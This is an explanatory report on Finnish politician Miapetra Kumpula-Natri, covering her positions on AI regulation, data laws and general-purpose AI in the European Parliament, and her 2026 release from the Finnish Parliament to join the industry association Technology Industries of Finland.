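Kumpula-Natri set out her general view of AI in a 2020 article for Social Europe, an online magazine on politics and economics. She asked whether the rapid growth in data would benefit society as a whole or a few global companies and people already wealthy. She did not want to stifle innovation, but she also did not want companies to use data in an "unregulated vacuum".

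She then turned to trust, writing that people tend to avoid or fear technology they do not understand, and that the benefits of digitalisation had so far gone mostly to educated people in large cities. She argued that Europe therefore needed more engineers and software developers, but also had to teach everyone else the basics, since small companies could hardly innovate with AI if their staff knew nothing about it.

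Her main example was Elements of AI, a free online course from the University of Helsinki and a partner company. They aimed to teach the basics of AI to 1% of Finns, about 55,000 people, and soon did. During its presidency of the Council in 2019, Finland extended the goal to 1% of all EU citizens, about 4.5 million people. By the time she wrote, more than 430,000 people from over 160 countries had taken the course, an impressive number for a university course but far short of the EU goal.

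She also saw the course as a way to bring more women into technology. Because AI learns from real-life data, it can copy and even strengthen existing prejudices, so she wanted a more diverse group of people to build and use it. Most of the course's students in the Nordic countries were women, as were more than 40% elsewhere. She added that the University of Helsinki later received 80% more applications from women for its computer science degree.

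She gave neither the starting number nor the trend for men, so it is hard to know how much of that rise the course caused. A more diverse workforce may notice bias sooner, but it does not remove bias from the data. Chiappetta argued similarly, against other members of AIDA, that diversity and data literacy do too little about unequal power and can shift the burden onto individuals. Kumpula-Natri's amendments of March 2022 partly meet this objection. They again promoted AI literacy, particularly for women and girls, but also put legal duties on the organisations that build and use AI.

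### Work, data and Europe's place in the world

In the same amendments, she wrote that AI could support workers and make workplaces safer. She was mainly concerned about software that manages people, for instance on delivery and transport platforms, where biased data can lead to unfair scoring. She wanted workers to know how such a system works, what personal data it uses and how their own behaviour affects its decisions. She also suggested a separate EU directive on assessing the impact of AI at work, which would protect workers through collective agreements or national law. This is a traditional Nordic approach, in which unions and employers settle much of the detail.

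Her work on data shaped her approach to AI. The Commission wanted shared European "data spaces" to supply AI developers with good data. She also wanted a fair and competitive data economy, with neutral intermediaries and more sharing between companies. These were central aims of the Data Governance Act and the Data Act. In her view, then, better access to data would help the public and make European companies more competitive in AI.

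On international questions, she mostly wanted Europe to make its own rules and promote them abroad. In 2020 she wrote that Europeans should not be satisfied with what others dictate, and that the EU should influence the digital world on the basis of its values. At the time, she was following the World Trade Organization's talks on electronic commerce for INTA. She was more open to outside influence on the definition of AI. In 2022 she asked the Commission to take note of work at the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies that includes the United States, as well as at UNESCO, the Council of Europe and international standards bodies. Maydell, whose draft named only the OECD, had stressed the need to keep allies on board.

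Kumpula-Natri was reportedly also a candidate for the post of the UN Secretary-General's first technology envoy. The post went to Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile in January 2021. Five days after his appointment, the UN put him on paid leave while it investigated allegations of workplace harassment, according to POLITICO.

### General-purpose AI and loss of control

Kumpula-Natri proposed rules for general-purpose AI in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She meant systems that perform widely useful functions, such as translation or answering questions, and that other companies can adapt.

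Under Maydell's draft, a company that put such a system to a specific use counted as its provider and had a provider's legal duties. The original developer would help by sharing technical expertise. Kumpula-Natri also made the company behind a high-risk use responsible, but wanted binding duties for the original developer. The developer would have to make the system transparent and open to auditing, and disclose the system's limits and possible risks to rights, the environment and society. Open-source developers would have the same duties.

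These rules were mainly meant to give the next company in the chain enough information to obey the law. Unlike her amendments, the final Act has a separate category for the most powerful models, whose developers must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks.

The Commission wanted people to be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, and Kumpula-Natri proposed an amendment so that people could also control those systems. This was the closest she came to addressing the loss of control of AI, but it concerned tools such as recruitment software. Her amendments, her *Social Europe* article and her remarks at the 2021 hearing do not discuss catastrophic risk or advanced AI escaping human control, and her views on those subjects are unknown.

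### Compared with other members

Members who wanted lighter rules worried most about Europe falling behind. The EPP Group called stifling innovation a risk in itself and took credit for preventing unnecessary burdens on companies that develop or use AI. In December 2021, Tudorache and other Renew members called for sandboxes where companies could experiment in an unregulated space. At a hearing a month earlier, Kosma Złotowski of the conservative ECR group asked whether a decision based on objective, well-structured data could be discriminatory at all. He suggested that overriding such decisions might amount to "manipulating the technology" for political ends.

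Supporters of stricter rules worried more about power and accountability. The Left group warned that sandboxes would let companies test AI without meeting all data protection requirements, and called them the industry lobby's main way to introduce high-risk systems. At the November hearing, Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens asked whether some decisions should be left entirely to people who could explain and justify them.

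Kumpula-Natri was between these camps. She supported sandboxes, but under official supervision and with testing suspended if a company could not reduce a serious risk. She accepted AI in sensitive decisions such as hiring, provided that people could get an explanation and challenge the result. She differed most clearly from the EPP on open-source AI. The EPP wanted exemptions for it, while she wanted its developers to follow the same rules on general-purpose systems as other developers.

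## Return to Helsinki and the move to an industry association, 2023–2026

Kumpula-Natri won a seat in the Finnish Parliament in the April 2023 election. She stood in Uusimaa, the region around Helsinki, instead of her old constituency of Vaasa. She was still a member of the European Parliament when she spoke in its debate on the AI Act that June, and she did not take up her Finnish seat until fifteen months after the election.

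### A seat in each parliament

The Finnish Constitution doesn't allow anyone to serve in the Finnish and European Parliaments at the same time. A Finnish member who serves in the European Parliament keeps the Finnish seat, but a substitute from the same party and constituency fills it during that time. Kumpula-Natri's first substitute was Helena Marttila, a social worker who had won 4,171 votes. Kumpula-Natri's official page at the Parliament of Finland lists Marttila as her replacement from 5 April 2023 to 16 July 2024.

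Kumpula-Natri wanted to finish her European term before returning to Helsinki, according to *Arkadianmäen ovi käy ennätystahtiin*, an article in the magazine *Suomen Kuvalehti* (Hemmilä, 2026). This suggests that she had planned to return all along, and she probably did not stand in the European election of June 2024. The article gives no other reason for her leaving Brussels.

Marttila stayed in Parliament when Kumpula-Natri returned, because the European election sent Maria Guzenina, another Social Democrat from Uusimaa, to Brussels, and Marttila became Guzenina's substitute. Minutes from Parliament (Eduskunta), *Pöytäkirjan muu asiakohta PTK 78/2024 vp* (2024), show that Marttila began substituting for Guzenina on 16 July, the day she stopped substituting for Kumpula-Natri.

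### Posts in Helsinki and Strasbourg

In September 2024 Kumpula-Natri became second vice-chair of the Grand Committee, which she had once chaired. She also joined the supervisory board of the innovation fund Sitra and the Economic Affairs Committee, which is probably the closest match in Helsinki to her old industry committee in Brussels.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing the Data Governance Act and the Data Act, laws she had negotiated. Finland's response was within the remit of the Grand Committee, where she was second vice-chair. The second vice-chair has limited power because she runs a meeting only when the chair and first vice-chair are away. It is unclear how much she personally shaped Finland's position.

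Her most senior post was in foreign affairs, as chair of parliament's delegation to the Council of Europe. Parliament elected her to the delegation on 12 September 2024, and she became its chair six days later. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the EU and with a wider membership. National parliaments send some of their members to its assembly, which debates and advises but cannot make law. Kumpula-Natri joined the assembly's Socialists, Democrats and Greens Group and sat on its political affairs committee and on the committee that checks whether member states keep their commitments.

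In January 2025, the assembly debated her report on developments in Ukraine. The assembly's message was that Europe had to show unwavering support for a just and lasting peace. That May, in *SDP's Kumpula-Natri*, Kumpula-Natri (2025) called on Finland and the EU to reform their security and defence capabilities. She argued that Russia's war had changed Europe's security environment and was testing the EU's ability to respond.

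She remained somewhat involved in digital policy. Project Liberty, an American initiative to give people more control over their data online, featured her at a summit in Washington in November 2024. Its speaker page lists the AI Act among the files on which she had been rapporteur or shadow rapporteur, but she was shadow rapporteur only for ITRE's opinion on the Act.

Her views are harder to establish on the newest disputes, which concern the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules and the proposed changes to the data laws. When she announced her next job in June 2026, she said that technology companies had a decisive role in the "global green and digital transition", but she did not mention the delay or the proposed changes.

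### The request of 22 June 2026

Kumpula-Natri's new job was at Technology Industries of Finland, which represents the country's technology companies. On the evening of Monday 22 June, just before the summer break, she emailed Parliament asking to be released from her seat from 30 September. If Parliament agreed, she would start work on 1 October.

In the letter, *Vapautuspyyntö edustajantoimesta* (2026), she explained that she would join the association's management team and take charge of exports, trade policy and the EU. Her argument for leaving rested on the association's size:

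- It was the largest member of EK, the Confederation of Finnish Industries.
- Its 1,800 member companies had a combined turnover of about €100 billion.
- They employed 335,000 people.
- They accounted for more than half of Finland's exports.

She wrote that these figures showed the job mattered to Finland and gave Parliament proper grounds to release her. They are good evidence that the association matters, but weaker evidence of the importance of one director's post within it.

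Taina Susiluoto, chief executive of Technology Industries of Finland, said in the association's *Miapetra Kumpula-Natri appointed Director responsible for EU and trade policy and exports* that it needed "strong leadership-level responsibility for advocacy" and expertise in technology policy. She said member companies exported 90% of their products and services, and that the EU increasingly made the decisions affecting their markets. Kumpula-Natri described the move as a natural continuation of her long-standing work.

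Demokraatti, a magazine with close ties to her own party, treated the news as more surprising. The headline of its article *Yllätys* (2026) called it a surprise and said that a Social Democratic member was becoming an employers' boss.

### What counts as a good enough reason

Under the Finnish Constitution, a member of parliament needs Parliament's permission to resign, which it may grant if it finds the reason acceptable. The Speaker's Council, made up of the Speaker, the deputy speakers and the committee chairs, gives its opinion before the full chamber decides.

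The Constitution does not define an acceptable reason for releasing a member, so Parliament relies heavily on precedent. *Kansanedustajan mahdollisuus saada vapautus edustajantoimesta* (Linna, 2026), a memo for Parliament last updated in May 2026, sets out those precedents. Linna, who heads the office that runs plenary sessions, counted 71 members released for new jobs since 1979. Parliament had refused two others, neither of whom was leaving for a new post. One complained of the moral decay of politics in 1991, and the other said in 1994 that he had given up political activity.

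Despite that count, Linna advised restraint. He reasoned that members stand for election voluntarily and voters choose them personally for a fixed term, so a new job should matter to society. High public office meets that test most easily. Among private-sector jobs, Linna thought leading positions in interest groups were especially likely to qualify. He also advised particular caution about taking a new job early in a term or taking a temporary post.

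Kumpula-Natri's move had several precedents. Since 2010 Parliament had released Matti Vanhanen, a former prime minister, to run the family businesses' association, and Jyri Häkämies to run EK. It had also released Sanna Lauslahti and Anne-Mari Virolainen, eight years apart, to run the pharmaceutical industry's association. In February 2026 it let Saara-Sofia Sirén leave to head the pension insurers' association, and the minutes in Eduskunta's *Pöytäkirjan asiakohta PTK 2/2026 vp* (2026) record no debate.

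However, all five were chief executives, while Kumpula-Natri would be a director on a management team under Susiluoto. This made her case somewhat weaker than theirs and may partly explain why the Speaker's Council wanted to know more about the post.

### The Speaker's Council and the release

On Tuesday 1 September the council received further information from Kumpula-Natri about the job. It also obtained an opinion from a constitutional law expert and had a memo on several decades of earlier requests. On Wednesday it backed her unanimously, Speaker Jussi Halla-aho said in Demokraatti's *Halla-aho* (2026).

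Halla-aho, of the right-wing Finns Party, gave two reasons for releasing Kumpula-Natri. Her request was not among the most questionable, and the term was nearly over, with an election due the following spring. But he said the general view was that the bar for leaving had sunk too low and in some cases had disappeared. The council wanted to raise it, and he did not think releasing her would undermine that aim.

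Kumpula-Natri told Demokraatti that she had read the recent memos on the subject and had expected a clear case. She said the delay meant some awkward extra days but changed nothing in practice. Still, she thought Parliament was right not to let people come and go as if it were a roadside inn. Tytti Tuppurainen, who led the SDP's group in Parliament, thought the council could have decided that Tuesday.

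The full chamber was due to vote on Thursday 3 September. It evidently approved the request, because her successor, Antti Rinne, could not have taken the seat otherwise. Rinne led the SDP from 2014 to 2020 and was briefly prime minister in 2019. He had won only 3,527 votes in 2023 and was third in line as a substitute in Uusimaa. Marttila was already sitting for Guzenina, and another seat had opened when Eemeli Peltonen died in 2025, so Rinne took the third vacancy.

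Rinne hesitated. He noted in Demokraatti's *Antti Rinne eduskuntaan noususta* (2026) that a substitute cannot turn down a seat in advance, so he would have had to enter Parliament and then ask to leave. A week later Demokraatti's *IS* (2026), citing the newspaper *Ilta-Sanomat*, reported that he would accept. He said in Demokraatti's *Antti Rinne tekee paluun* (2026) that he felt refusing would send slightly the wrong signal. The article gave the day of his return as Thursday 1 October, the same day Kumpula-Natri was due to start at the association.

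### A record number of departures?

According to Hemmilä, Kumpula-Natri's request was the 20th of the term to leave or suspend a seat, the most since the war years. She was also the first person to make two such requests in one term.

Both records are less dramatic than they sound. Kumpula-Natri spent her first absence finishing her European term. Ten other members, half of Hemmilä's total, left for the European Parliament on a single day in July 2024. Linna listed only seven members released for other jobs between the 2023 election and early May 2026. Kumpula-Natri brought that to about eight, compared with ten in the 2015–2018 term. Turnover was unusually high mostly because voters had elected so many sitting members to the European Parliament.

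The kind of job members leave for may matter more than how many leave. According to Linna, Parliament came to accept a slightly wider range of posts as a reason to leave over the past decade. In the 1980s, members mostly left to become provincial governors or city managers, or to run state agencies. Three of the eight members who have left since 2023, including Kumpula-Natri, went to industry associations.

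### What the association wants

Technology Industries of Finland lobbies for companies ranging from machine builders to software firms. Many of the machines these companies make are connected products, so the Data Act that Kumpula-Natri negotiated applies directly to them.

The association, called Teknologiateollisuus in Finnish, published its technology policy goals on 2 October, the day after she was due to start. It wants Finland to be Europe's leading country for technology-based business by 2035, and it asked for a clear choice of priority technologies and stronger political leadership (Teknologiateollisuus, 2026).

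Teknologiateollisuus' views on regulation are clearer in *Puolueet löysivät tekoälyn, mutta kuka johtaisi teknologiapolitiikkaa?* (2026), in which its experts reviewed the programmes of five Finnish parties. They called for predictable rules and praised the centre-right National Coalition Party for promising to write no more than the EU minimum into Finnish law. Such a promise would make little difference to the core duties of the Data Act or the AI Act, which apply directly in every member state. It would matter more for a directive, which each country turns into its own law. In 2022 Kumpula-Natri had suggested a directive on AI at work, and under the minimum approach Finland would add no protection beyond what such a directive required.

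The experts liked much of the SDP's programme, including its targets for research funding and its plans to get more value from data. They had three main complaints:

- **AI.** They thought that the party wrote about AI more as a risk to manage than as an opportunity, and that it offered few ways to speed up adoption beyond training.
- **Digital tax.** The party's proposed tax would weaken the data economy on which it was counting for growth.
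- **Cloud services.** Requiring public authorities to keep their data on Finnish servers was heavy-handed. The association preferred to classify data by risk and set common European security requirements for cloud services.

These are the association's positions, and Kumpula-Natri has not publicly endorsed them. But her new job puts her in an organisation that openly disagrees with her party on digital policy. If she started as planned, she has been there for three weeks.

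### Arguments for and against the move

The case for the move rests mainly on Kumpula-Natri's expertise. Few people in Finland have spent as long negotiating EU digital law, and companies that have to follow it can use someone who knows why the rules were written as they were. Tuppurainen argued that the appointment showed how a career in the SDP could build skills that Finnish companies needed. She also rejected any comparison with members who serve only briefly in Parliament, since Kumpula-Natri had spent decades in elected office.

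The same expertise is why such moves can cause concern. In public office she learned who the officials are, how the procedures work and what the other parties will accept. An employer who hires her gains some of that advantage over smaller groups that cannot afford to recruit a former lawmaker.

Linna also worried about members' independence. Drawing on the legal scholar Mikael Hidén, he wrote that Parliament should preferably accept only reasons that people could hardly use to pressure or tempt a member into leaving. In 1950, Parliament refused Toivo Sormunen's request to leave on medical grounds. He spoke in favour of the request, but most members concluded that his party had pushed him into making it.

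This principle fits poorly with Linna's view that leading posts in interest groups are especially likely to qualify, because a good job offer is an obvious way to tempt someone. Neither he nor Halla-aho suggested that anyone had acted improperly in Kumpula-Natri's case. The council had to decide whether the job was a good enough reason to give up a seat. Its approval does not show whether her future employer's interests had ever influenced her work as a lawmaker.

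The timing is a smaller concern. From 22 June to 30 September, the association had already chosen her as director while she was still a member of parliament with a senior post on the committee that decides Finland's EU positions. The summer break covered most of that period, leaving about a month of ordinary parliamentary work.
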